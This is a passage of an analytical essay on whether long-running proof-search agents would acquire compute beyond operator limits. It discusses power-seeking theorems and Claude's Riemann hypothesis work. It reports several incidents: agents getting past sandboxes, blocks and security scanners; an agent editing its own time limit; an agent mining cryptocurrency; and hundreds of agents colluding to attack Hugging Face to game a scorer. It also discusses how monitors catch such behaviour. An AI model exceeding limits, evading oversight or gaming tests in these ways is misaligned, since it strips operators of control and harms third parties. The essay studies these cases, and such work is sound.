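- only finding a proof by the deadline counts, not how soon or at what expense;
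- an operator who notices the second machine ends the run before it has found a proof, and would not otherwise have stopped it.

Some of these assumptions matter less than they seem to. If a failed setup had no further consequences, the prover would lose only three hours of search. In the 72-hour run with a τ of 100 hours, trying would be worthwhile even with a 6% chance of getting the machine. The incentive would be stronger for an agent that could give the setup to a subagent and keep searching, because it would lose almost nothing by trying, and the six-hour minimum would nearly disappear.

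### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The example is about one known goal, whereas Turner and colleagues prove theorems about what is best for most goals in a given environment. They model the environment as a Markov decision process with a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, which determines the next state, possibly with some randomness. A reward function assigns a number to each state. The agent's policy is optimal if it yields the most total reward, where a reward one step later counts for γ times as much, with γ between 0 and 1.

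They define the power of a state s as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

Here V(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent collects starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent gets whatever it does next. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down can only stay in that state, so the power there is 1/2, the average of one random number. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in the better one, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With n states to choose from, the power is n/(n + 1).

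The theorems rely on swapping rewards between states. Suppose an agent can either shut down or keep running and settle in one of three other states. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 to these four final states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so in the other 18, an agent that cares about its long-run average reward does best to keep running. Turner and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of environments, if one part of the environment contains a copy of another, going to the larger part is optimal under at least as many rearrangements of any reward function as going to the smaller part. Since shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, avoiding it is optimal under most reward functions.

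Turner and colleagues only conjecture, rather than prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources, such as additional machines, when γ is close to 1. They also describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions, much as acquiring a second machine is in a five-hour run. Their proofs assume optimal policies and an agent that sees the full state of its environment, and they acknowledge that learned policies in complex environments are rarely optimal. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, later work extended the results to some suboptimal policies and to agents that learn internal goals.

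Thorstad's main objection is that counting rearranged rewards reveals little about any actual agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a person who prefers robbery, but this doesn't mean he could easily have become that person. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the share of rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one.

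He also replaces the environment's single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so one could make agents safe by offering them such a network. That may seem absurd, because a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states alike. If so, the number of states is a poor guide to the agent's behaviour, and a poor reason to expect it to avoid shutdown.

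This objection is convincing for provers, since nobody draws their goals at random. But it doesn't affect the example of the second machine, because that calculation uses the prover's own goal and doesn't depend on what is true of most goals.

Gallow reaches a mixed result by a different route, imagining a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are a random sample from all possible ones. Even then, rationality biases Sia towards preserving her desires, leaving less to chance, and choosing acts that offer more choices later. These biases can be slight. In one example with three options that differ in how much they leave to chance, she picks the most predictable one 38% of the time and the least predictable 29% of the time. Gallow finds no bias towards acquiring resources as such. A second machine would give Sia more choices later, but it would also make the future harder to predict. In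 an online discussion of a draft, Gallow writes that the biases towards more choices and less chance conflict for power-seeking plans, and that it's hard to tell which is stronger.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to both critics and defends part of the thesis. If power is the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, an agent with unknown goals is at least as likely to choose more of it as less. But many pairs of options can't be ranked by power at all. Suppose a run has four possible outcomes: a proof, a disproof, no result, or a crash. One option lets the agent rule out any outcome it likes and makes the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the others. Which is better depends on the agent:

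| Agent | Value of ruling out one outcome | Value of raising one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Content with anything except a crash | 1 | 5/6 |
| Content only with a proof | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A prover with no other goals is like the second agent. It has little interest in power in general but a strong interest in whatever makes a proof more likely, which often includes compute. Tarsney concludes that the thesis is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and may be uninformative about agents in a world like the present one, where seeking power carries risks and requires sacrifices. A prover deciding whether to log in to another machine is clearly in the latter position, so the details of its situation matter more than the general thesis.

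Philosophers also disagree about what it means for an action to promote a goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of this, and criticizes the two main kinds, one based on probability and the other on how well an action fits the goal. The payback example uses probability and explicitly compares the run with the same run without the second machine, so it can leave the general question open.

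### Incentive, disposition and opportunity

The payback example and the theorems are about incentives. A system has an incentive to acquire compute if doing so would, on balance, help it achieve its objective. A disposition is the trained model's tendency to acquire compute when it can. An opportunity is a feature of the environment that lets it do so, such as a working login or a machine that accepts new jobs.

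A system needs a disposition to take compute and an opportunity to do so, but it may not need an incentive. A model that has learned to start ten subagents for every task will start them even to add 1 and 2, where they don't help. The incentive matters mainly because it can lead to the disposition. This may happen in training, if runs that got more compute earned more reward, or during a run, if the model works out that another machine would help.

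When a model reasons its way to the idea of acquiring compute, the incentive that matters is the one it believes it has. For instance, h1's prompt claims that compute is unlimited, which could remove the incentive. A penalty can't deter a model if the operator never mentions it and the model didn't learn about it in training.

Operators can separately remove an agent's opportunities to take compute through isolation, change its disposition through training, and change its incentive through penalties or larger budgets. Observing a prover that had no opportunity to take compute, like those in FrontierMath Erdős, reveals little about its disposition. An agent that does start an unauthorized process has not necessarily weighed the advantages and disadvantages. It may have copied what programmers commonly do or misread its instructions.

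### Shah's argument about training time

In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, Rohin Shah gave a reason to doubt that training would produce the more alarming dispositions. Shah leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind but was speaking for himself.

Shah accepts that developers could easily train a model to be deceptive by accident. But he expects them to run reinforcement learning on tasks that last a week or a month at most. He thinks the natural prediction is that the model will take any opportunity to get a high score by the end of that period. Convergent subgoals lead to something like taking over the world only if an agent has much longer-term ambitions. Shah grants that habits learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones, and he knows of no argument that rules this out, but he doesn't expect it by default.

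The figure differs between the interview's transcript and its summary. In the transcript, Shah says "a week or a month at most" about what developers may do in future. The summary, by the host, Wiblin, shortens this to a week and describes it as present practice. The interview was also some months old when it came out. According to a note in the transcript, it took place before the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from February 2026.

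One objection to Shah's prediction is that training tasks are getting longer. Developers want agents that can work for days or weeks, and one way to get them is to train on tasks of that length. By Shah's own reasoning, longer tasks would weaken his prediction. Outsiders can't easily tell how long the training tasks have become. A six-week run doesn't imply training on six-week tasks, because notes and checked files let a model keep working for much longer than any of its training tasks lasted.

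A week is long enough, however, to make extra compute worth acquiring. In the payback example, the second machine was worth getting in any run of more than six hours. Over a training task of 168 hours with a τ of 100 hours, it would raise the success rate from 81% to 96%. If the training environment had spare machines within reach and no penalty for using them, reinforcement learning would reward the model for taking them, which is the sort of short-term opportunism that Shah expects. His argument is a good reason to doubt that training on proofs would produce Minsky's machine, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a prover would take an extra server. That depends more on whether the model had the chance to take extra compute in training, and what happened when it did.

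Shah also says that aligned models will pursue convergent subgoals, since most of these are useful whatever the goal. For example, an aligned prover that needs more compute might ask its operator for another day. It has the same incentive as a prover that extends its own deadline, so an incentive to acquire more compute is not in itself a sign of misalignment.

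## The Riemann hypothesis as thought experiment and as an actual project

In Minsky's and Bostrom's stories, a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis takes a planet or a solar system for its hardware, and has no operator it can ask for more compute. In 2026, Claude worked on the hypothesis with Anthropic staff in two projects. In both, the people involved wanted the search to succeed, so they had a reason to give it the compute it needed.

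The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs at which the function equals zero. The negative even numbers are zeros and cause no difficulty. Riemann conjectured that all the other zeros, which are complex numbers, lie on the critical line, where the real part is 1/2. A proof has to cover all of them, but mathematicians had made partial progress by showing that at least a certain share lie on the line. Until August 2026, the best result was 41.6%.

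### The attempt in August

Jarred Sumner, the staff member who started the August run, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reports that Claude tried 650 ideas in the first session and that none worked. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026) describes the second session in an appendix. Sumner opened it by asking for "a big leap of faith". Claude replied that the 106 ideas that had survived review were all restated theorems, equivalents of the hypothesis, numerical checks or near-tautologies. It wrote that more confidence would not help because confidence "is not an input" to whether a proof holds up.

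After more encouragement, Claude agreed to make a full attempt and sent out 23 subagents with different approaches. Each had to name the first step in its argument that it could not justify, and test its ideas on functions that resemble the zeta function but for which the corresponding hypothesis is false. An argument that also works for those functions must contain a mistake. Most of the subagents reported clear failures.

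A subagent called E2 was trying to find an upper limit on the number of zeros off the line. That approach failed, but E2 noticed that a related count gave a lower limit on the number of zeros on the line. The argument uses a matrix that one can calculate from the prime numbers. Suppose there are 120 zeros in some range, all different. The calculation shows that the matrix has at least 90 positive eigenvalues, ignoring small errors. Each zero on the line can account for one of them. Zeros off the line come in pairs, and each pair can also account for only one. With s zeros on the line and p pairs off it,

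s + 2p = 120 and s + p ≥ 90.

Subtracting gives p ≤ 30, so s is at least 60. At least half of the zeros are therefore on the line.

Claude first thought this was probably wrong, since mathematicians had needed decades to reach 41.6%. It assigned three subagents to attack different parts of the argument without seeing each other's work, and all three found that the argument held. Sumner then asked whether the bound could go higher. Another subagent found a stronger inequality that raised it to two thirds, and a better choice of test functions raised it to 67.2%.

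By then, more compute would have helped little with this question. Claude proved that no argument using only the same information about the zeros can show that more than 68.2% of them are both unrepeated and on the line. After ten independent reviews, Claude wrote that the result was "past the point where more of me looking at it adds information" and asked for a human expert. Unlike Bostrom's paperclip maker, which might keep recounting its 32 paperclips, Claude stopped checking once another check seemed to be worth very little.

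Much of Claude's persistence came from Sumner's "keep going" messages. Without them, it might have stopped after the first session. Anthropic suggests that Claude was sceptical because it had learned in training how hard open problems are and how limited AI models are. A prover that needs this much encouragement is unlike Minsky's machine, but this is less reassuring than it seems because any operator can put the encouragement in a prompt, as the scaffolds of AxProverBase and h1 already do.

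### Resources in the published transcript

Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is an annotated transcript of E2's work on the night of 3 August. E2 worked for 3 hours and 34 minutes without receiving messages from people or other agents. That figure covers only a single subagent, and Sumner could still write to the main session, where Claude was coordinating the work.

The transcript also includes the messages that led to E2's launch. Sumner had asked for more ideas and directions. Claude listed seven and decided on its own to start subagents on four of them. It left the other three to Sumner, as an operator would want, with the remark "say the word and they go too". There is no sign that Claude went beyond what Sumner allowed, but starting the four is an example of a search that grows without anyone approving each addition.

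E2 was mildly short of compute. It ran on a 64-core machine that was busy with other work, which slowed several calculations, according to the annotations. Also according to the annotations, E2 made no network calls and sent nothing to the 31 other agents it could have contacted. So it did not rent a server, although other subagents in the session had network access and used it to search the literature.

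In the transcript, Claude instructed E2 to save a report file within its first ten tool calls. The software running the session blocked the attempt with the message "Subagents should return findings as text, not write report files." E2 then created the same file with a shell command. The message applied to report files whichever tool wrote them, but E2 followed the instruction that served its task. The annotations describe this as a tooling detail, and it did no harm, but an agent that treats a refusal as a fault in one tool could respond the same way to a limit on the machines it may use.

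The transcript is weak evidence about what E2 considered doing. The export doesn't contain the model's private reasoning, so a 32-minute silence appears only as a gap. Claude replaced most of the tool calls with summaries, and Anthropic removed the usage counters and the details of other processes on the machine. A reader would need these missing parts to know how much compute the session used or whether E2 thought about getting more.

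### The proof in November

In August, James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American for its article *No, AI Didn’t Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* that there was "no pathway" from this kind of work to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic also said it did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to one. The proof that Alpöge released on 20 November used a different approach.

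It descends from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov for a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method counts points by constructing a function that vanishes several times at each of them. If a function has at most D zeros, counting repeats, and vanishes m times at each of N points, then N × m ≤ D. With D = 1,000 and m = 20, for example, there can be at most 50 points. Checking that a function vanishes repeatedly at a point requires derivatives, which whole numbers don't have.

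The substitute is a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. In passages of his note quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, Alpöge says he guided the work to the right setting and Claude then suggested how long the chain should be. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain has √X lifts, so a sum over the first trillion numbers takes a million. He also says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. According to Hindustan Times, he admits that he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his own description of them "might make zero sense".

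Accounts differ on when the work began. The first entry in Alpöge's timeline, for 6 October, reads "Stepanov determinant". Head Topics takes this as the day the research started in earnest, while thezvi takes it as the day OpenAI announced a result of that name. The second reading is plausible, because OpenAI released hundreds of results in October and Alpöge writes that one of the ideas he started from was "already new and shocking". Both could be true if he began as soon as the result came out. The timeline's final entry comes 41 days after 6 October, which fits the "about six weeks" in Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) instead describes months of work. Six weeks is therefore a reasonable estimate of the project's length, but not a measured running time.

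The verification is much better documented. On 21 November, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative stated that they had "full confidence" in the proof and certified both the statement and the proof as correct. Mint reports that two of the checkers they used, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, adds that two independent tools matched the library's five main theorems to their intended statements. When Sutherland updated his log on 22 November, a replay of the full export through Lean's own kernel was still running. The library also proves the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not for wider classes of functions.

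The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, had not decided by early December whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

### What is missing from the public record

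Reports of the project give the exact number of lines in the proof, but not the amount of compute, the number of agents or the length of the longest unattended run. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement did not name the version of Claude, and later coverage mentions only an internal version. Anthropic declined to comment for Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* notes that the published documents contain no procedure the public could repeat.

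The size of the proof still allows a rough guess at the compute. The agents in Lu and colleagues' tensor network project wrote about 476 tokens, at a cost of about nine cents, for each line of Lean in their library. At the same rates, the 17,374,215 lines of the Riemann proof would have taken

17.4 million lines × 476 tokens ≈ 8.3 billion tokens

and cost about $1.5 million. That is more than 250 times the output of the August run. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, since scripts may have generated much of the code and the models were different. Alpöge's remark that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages is no help, because he later apologized for the figure as a joke.

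The code's length also limits how closely anyone can have supervised the work. A person reading one line per second, day and night, would need 201 days to finish it. Alpöge could steer the mathematics and read summaries, but he can't have read most of what the project produced while it was running.

### The five premises in the two projects

The argument that a prover has reason to acquire compute rested on five premises. The two projects met some of them much more clearly than others:

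| Premise | August attempt | November proof |
|---|---|---|
| The system chooses actions by their effect on finding a proof | Partly: Claude worked hard but was sceptical, and Sumner supplied persistence | Unknown: Alpöge steered, and the logs are not public |
| Some actions would gain compute | Yes: Claude could start subagents, and some had network access | Unknown: there is no public account of the tools |
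| More compute raises the chance of a proof | Doubtful for the methods it tried | Probably, once there was a workable approach |
| The run is long enough to repay the effort | Yes: a day and a half | Yes: about six weeks |
| Nothing outweighs the gain | Unclear: Claude could get more subagents by asking | Probably false for taking compute, if the operator was willing to supply it |

Minsky's and Bostrom's stories assume that a lack of hardware holds the machine back. In August, 60 subagents failed to produce a proof, and adding more to the same lines of attack would probably not have helped. Alpöge attributes the difference in November to an idea about where to look, followed by Claude's work in that setting. The later project may also have had a better model and far more compute, so comparing the two projects can't separate these causes. But the August failure was weak evidence of what a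 different approach could achieve three months later.

The operator's willingness to supply compute matters even more for the comparison. We can infer fairly safely that Anthropic supplied the compute in November, because Alpöge works there, reportedly used an internal model, and consulted the company's leadership about the announcement. A company that sells AI models also has an interest in a famous proof. Its researchers would want more compute for the search for the same reason as the machine in the story, and they can get it without breaking any rules.

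The earlier example of a second machine can show how this changes the incentive. In the 72-hour run with a τ of 100 hours, taking the machine raised the chance of a proof from 51% to 75%. Now suppose the prover can ask instead. It keeps searching while it waits, and after an hour the operator either connects a second machine or refuses. If the operator agrees, the prover gets

1 + 2 × 71 = 143 hours' worth of searching,

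which gives it a 76% chance. If the operator refuses, the chance is still 51%. Which option is better depends on the risk of being stopped and on how likely the operator is to agree:

| Risk of being stopped after taking the machine | Asking is better if the chance of a yes is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 20% | 35% |
| 32% or more | 0% |

If the operator nearly always grants requests for compute, a prover does better by asking, even if nobody would ever notice a theft, so it has no reason to steal, whatever it would do in other circumstances. The example doesn't cover a prover that asks, is refused, and takes the machine anyway. A refusal doesn't remove the original incentive, although it may make the operator more watchful. The Riemann project provides evidence about this case only if someone refused a request, and no public account mentions a refusal.

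There is also no report that Claude acquired compute without permission in either project. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely an incident was to become public. Suppose, for illustration, that the November project initially had a 5% chance of an incident. If the public would have heard about only one incident in ten by now, the lack of a report lowers the estimate to 4.5%. If independent reviewers had read complete logs and would have caught nine in ten, the lack of a report would lower it to 0.5%. The November project has no public logs, so it is much closer to the 4.5% case.

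### Warning sign or special case

Many people in AI safety saw the proof as a sign of danger even without any incident. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" in a post that thezvi quotes. He compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which would not be weapons-grade, though the same process might soon produce uranium that is. He argues that the methods should carry over to anything with a definite test, including making AI better at building AI.

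Understanding AI takes this possibility seriously but also considers the opposite, that the ability to prove the hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. AI models could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Proof search has an unusual advantage because Lean can check every attempt automatically, while no program can do this for a wedding.

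The two readings differ on how far the skill generalizes. The proof alone can't settle that, but it is stronger evidence about how well people can predict such results. According to Understanding AI, expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that another of the Millennium problems, the Clay Institute's prize problems, would be solved by the end of the year. Terence Tao had suggested 2050 as a date for a proof of the hypothesis 35 days before the announcement. The surprise would mean less if the problem turned out to be easier than its reputation suggests. A draft proof of more than 900 pages by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI, could be evidence of that, but Masullo says it is far from ready.

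The disagreement matters less for compute acquisition than it first appears. Getting another machine has a clear test, because the job either starts or it doesn't, so Yudkowsky's reading implies that models will become good at it. It also mostly involves shell commands and logins, which are closer to coding than to planning a wedding, so a model could have the skill even if the narrower reading is right. Both readings are about ability, so neither helps predict whether a model would use that ability after its operator had set a limit.

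## What long-running agents have done on meeting a limit

Developers and outside investigators have published several accounts of agents that met a limit partway through a task. Most of these agents sought something other than compute, and none is known to have been working on a proof, but the accounts are the best available evidence of how a long-running proof-search agent might behave.

Suppose a prover's 72 hours are almost over and it has no proof. It can respond in four ways:

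- It stops and reports, handing over its lemmas with a note of what is missing.
- It asks for more, such as another day or a second machine.
- It works within the limit, perhaps by dropping the least promising lemmas.
- It goes past the limit, by changing the deadline or carrying on elsewhere without permission.

Whether an action exceeds a limit depends on what the operator allows. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes a research system whose coding agent manages its own time limit for running code, up to a fixed ceiling. That agent can give a slow calculation another hour and stay within its limits, but the same change would exceed the limit in a system whose operator had fixed the time.

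It also matters what the agent is trying to get. In the published cases, agents sought compute, time, information, a better score, or the access they needed to complete a last step.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published that July, describes unwanted behaviour during limited internal use. The incidents came from other tasks, and OpenAI does not connect any of them with the disproof.

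One task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. It had been told to post results only to Slack, but under the contest's rules, entrants submit them publicly on GitHub. The sandbox blocked outside access, but the model kept trying for an hour, found a weakness and published its result. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cite it.

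The model gained no compute from this. It was trying to finish the task as the contest's rules described it. The conflicting instructions may explain why it first tried GitHub, but they don't explain its actions over the next hour well, because the block was a strong hint about which instruction OpenAI wanted it to follow.

Earlier models gave up on the GitHub step. OpenAI describes them as less persistent and says they generally stopped and returned to the user when they met such a restriction. But it also says that in the speedrun they "did not manage to find vulnerabilities", so some of them may have looked. If so, part of the difference was skill, and the earlier models were less obedient than they appeared.

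In another incident, a user asked the model to solve a problem that OpenAI does not name. The model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and it tried to retrieve them. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it disguised what it was doing from the scanner. Its comments openly gave the reason for these steps, so it did not hide them from the user. The model was seeking information, as h1's model was when it searched the computer for a stored solution to a theorem.

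OpenAI paused access to the model and added safeguards. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low-severity. Three of the missed incidents are public:

- The model noticed that a resource it had been using was gone. It began exploring and logging in to other machines assigned to the same user, and tried without success to enter machines belonging to other employees. OpenAI saw no good reason for this.
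- Many of the model's processes had frozen, and every new command hung. It issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on that machine, but this command timed out too.
- To use a project-management tool, the model started a second coding session with fewer restrictions than it needed.

The login incident is the closest to compute acquisition, because it involved other machines and followed the loss of a resource. But exploring a machine is different from running a search on it, and OpenAI does not report that the model moved any work to those machines. The model may have been looking for the missing resource. The resource may even have been missing because of the replay, since OpenAI acknowledges it could not reconstruct the original environments perfectly.

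When its processes froze, the model tried to recover compute it already had. The command failed, but if it had worked, it could have destroyed other work on the same machine. The extra permissions for the coding session brought no benefit, which suggests they came from habit or a mistake. An agent can therefore go past a limit without an incentive to do so.

### A longer time limit

The clearest case of an agent trying to get more running time comes from the AI Scientist, a 2024 system from the company Sakana AI and two universities that proposes machine-learning experiments, runs them and writes papers about the results. According to *The AI Scientist* (2024), when experiments exceeded their time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising incidents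 in AI research, shows one of these edits, in which the system raised the limit from two hours to four after an experiment reached it.

The agent exceeded a limit to continue its task, as the argument about compute acquisition predicts. Doing so can be worthwhile even in a short run, because changing a number in a file takes seconds. The second machine in the earlier example was worthwhile only in runs of more than six hours.

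The edit is weaker evidence that the system was weighing the value of more time. Programmers routinely raise a time limit when a slow job hits it, just as Lean users raise the heartbeat limit, and a model trained on their code could have copied the habit. The published accounts don't establish whether the system recognized this limit as a rule from its operators. The limit was also easy to change. The 2024 paper reports "minimal direct sandboxing", although the developers later recalled a "controlled sandbox" in *AI Finds A Way*.

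In another run, the AI Scientist added a line that made its experiment restart itself. Each copy started another, and the number of processes grew until a person had to intervene. The developers suggest the system was trying to run for longer and raise its chance of success. This looks more like a programming error, because an endless chain of copies is a bad way to finish an experiment. A monitor that measured only compute use would have recorded a sharp rise whether the cause was an error or an attempt to get more time.

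### Cryptocurrency mining during training

ROME is an open-source model for agent tasks such as programming. Its developers report in *Let It Flow* (2025) that a firewall at Alibaba Cloud, the cloud service they used, flagged suspicious traffic from their training servers. They first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. When the alerts kept coming back, they compared the times with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was using tools and running code.

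Some of the traffic was consistent with cryptocurrency mining, and the developers conclude that the model had mined using GPUs meant for its training. It had also opened an unauthorized connection to a machine outside the company's network. The prompts contained no instruction to do either, and neither was necessary for the tasks.

The model diverted chips that its operators had already provided, which left less compute for training, although at first this looks like a more serious case of compute-seeking than the AI Scientist's edit. There is also no sign that the model had reached a limit. Coins could in principle pay for a server, but the developers do not report that the model tried to buy one or reasoned about doing so.

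They describe the mining as "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning, which doesn't specify what goal the mining served. If it didn't help with the tasks, it should not have earned more reward, so the usual argument for convergent subgoals doesn't explain it.

A malicious software package might explain the mining traffic. It could start mining as soon as the agent installed it, so the traffic would coincide with the agent's tool calls. The developers' statement that the model was "proactively initiating" the relevant calls counts against this explanation. However, their account includes no log excerpts, episode count or estimate of the compute lost, so it is hard for anyone else to judge.

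### The Hugging Face incident

The largest documented case was in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string. Hundreds of the agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

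About 30–40% of the exercises had no valid solution, because the specified weakness was not enough to reach the string. The chance of solving them was zero at every budget, as it is for a prover working on a false statement. A prover can try to refute the statement, but these agents had no such way to finish. Many began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them found an unauthorized way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and about 700 joined the attack.

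The agents' main goal was a passing score. They had already worked out how to produce the secret strings, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any string obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find information at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. The belief that drove the attack was false. OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings they had.

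Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest period. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
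| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These figures support the finding that the scorer was the main motive. They don't rule out that some agents wanted compute, which could be part of the interest in infrastructure. The investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully, and none of their twelve searches through the full set of transcripts looked for agents seeking compute.

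The agents gained control, without permission, of a sandbox that another organization had rented from Modal, a cloud provider. This was compute acquisition, but the agents used the sandbox more for its easier access to the internet, which they then used to attack Hugging Face, than for its processing power.

The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to another agent that had the same exercise and much more budget left. Its work could then continue after its own budget ran out, using compute that OpenAI had granted to the other agent. Agents with little budget left volunteered for experiments that could end their runs, so that others could learn from the results.

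One agent agreed to such an experiment even though it still had a very large budget. It believed the scorer would fail it whatever it did, and reasoned that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero". This fits the premise that compute is worth acquiring only if it raises the chance of success. The agent was willing to give up the compute it had once it thought more could not help it pass.

The exercises clearly told each agent which weakness to use, so conflicting instructions do not explain the behavior well. The agents often recognized that they had gone beyond what was allowed. One justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". Training may have contributed. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, and the agents may have treated messages from each other as instructions.

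Almost none of the agents considered the more cautious responses to a limit. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent thought about alerting a human, and no agent did so. Some saw no easy way to reach one. One agent asked the other agents for permission to email the owner of a dataset, and dropped the plan when one of them refused on ethical grounds. An operator who wants a prover to request more time therefore needs to give it a way to contact a person.

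About 95% of the agents ran on what OpenAI calls a "highly-persistent internal model". Wijk and colleagues do not say that this is the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture, so the incident should not be attributed to that model.

### Missing counts and rival explanations

These incidents show that agents sometimes exceed limits, but not how often. Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 stories because they were surprising, and few people write up a run that reached its limit and stopped. OpenAI doesn't say in how many sessions its long-horizon model encountered a restriction. The AI Scientist produced hundreds of papers in a week, and its developers say only that it "occasionally" tried to run for longer.

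The Hugging Face investigation allows a rough calculation. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If that means 20,000 or more, the 1,200 on the message board were at most

1,200 / 20,000 = 6%.

But this figure doesn't measure the share of agents willing to break a rule, because OpenAI chose most of the transcripts it shared by searching for agents that had used the board, and other agents may have cheated without finding the board. Of 533 agents already active on the board before the attack, more than 90% joined in. An agent's behaviour seems to have depended heavily on what it came across.

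Most of the accounts come from the developers. A company has little reason to invent an embarrassing incident, so their reports are good evidence that the events happened. They are weaker evidence of how often such events happen and how serious they are, because the company also makes those judgements. Wijk and colleagues were more independent and took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, and some of the agents in the attack ran on that model.

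Small details can also change what an incident means. In an early safety test of whether GPT-4 had the skills to copy itself to rented servers, the model got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA. Dharna and colleagues point out that the researchers had suggested hiring a worker and provided the account, though press reports presented this as the model's own idea. GPT-4 did come up with the false claim it made to the worker, that it had a vision impairment.

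A system can appear to cheat without planning to. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, looks for mathematical constructions by having a language model rewrite programs and keeping those that score well. One of its developers told Dharna and colleagues that some programs altered the stored answer used to check them. Because FunSearch favours any program with a high score, it could keep using this trick without understanding it.

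An experiment could help show whether a prover takes extra compute because of an incentive or out of habit. Researchers could give it a hard theorem and access to a spare machine, tell it not to use the machine, and vary only the time left. A prover that follows the incentive should leave the machine alone near the deadline, when too little time remains for setting it up to be worthwhile, and look for more time instead. One that acts out of habit should start extra jobs about equally often however much time is left. None of the published incidents includes such a comparison.

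### What would count as compute acquisition for a proof

A case would have to meet four conditions:

1. The system is searching for a proof or disproof of a mathematical statement.
2. Its operator has set a limit that the system knows about or could easily discover.
3. The system obtains, or tries to obtain, compute, running time or machines beyond that limit without permission.
4. It wants them for the search.

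A request for another day would not count as an agent deliberately acquiring compute beyond its limit, and neither would extra machines that a cloud service adds automatically. Astra's accidental overspending in FrontierMath Erdős would not count either, because Epoch AI's software gave it the wrong prices. To confirm a case, investigators would need a record of the limit, the full log of the system's actions, and usage data showing what ran on the extra compute.

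| Case | Task | What the system sought | Extra compute, time or machines? | For use in the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model, speedrun | Training a small language model | Permission to finish | No | Not applicable |
| OpenAI model, private solutions | A problem OpenAI does not name | Information | No | Not applicable |
| OpenAI model, other machines | Not stated | Unclear | Yes, it logged in to other machines | Unclear |
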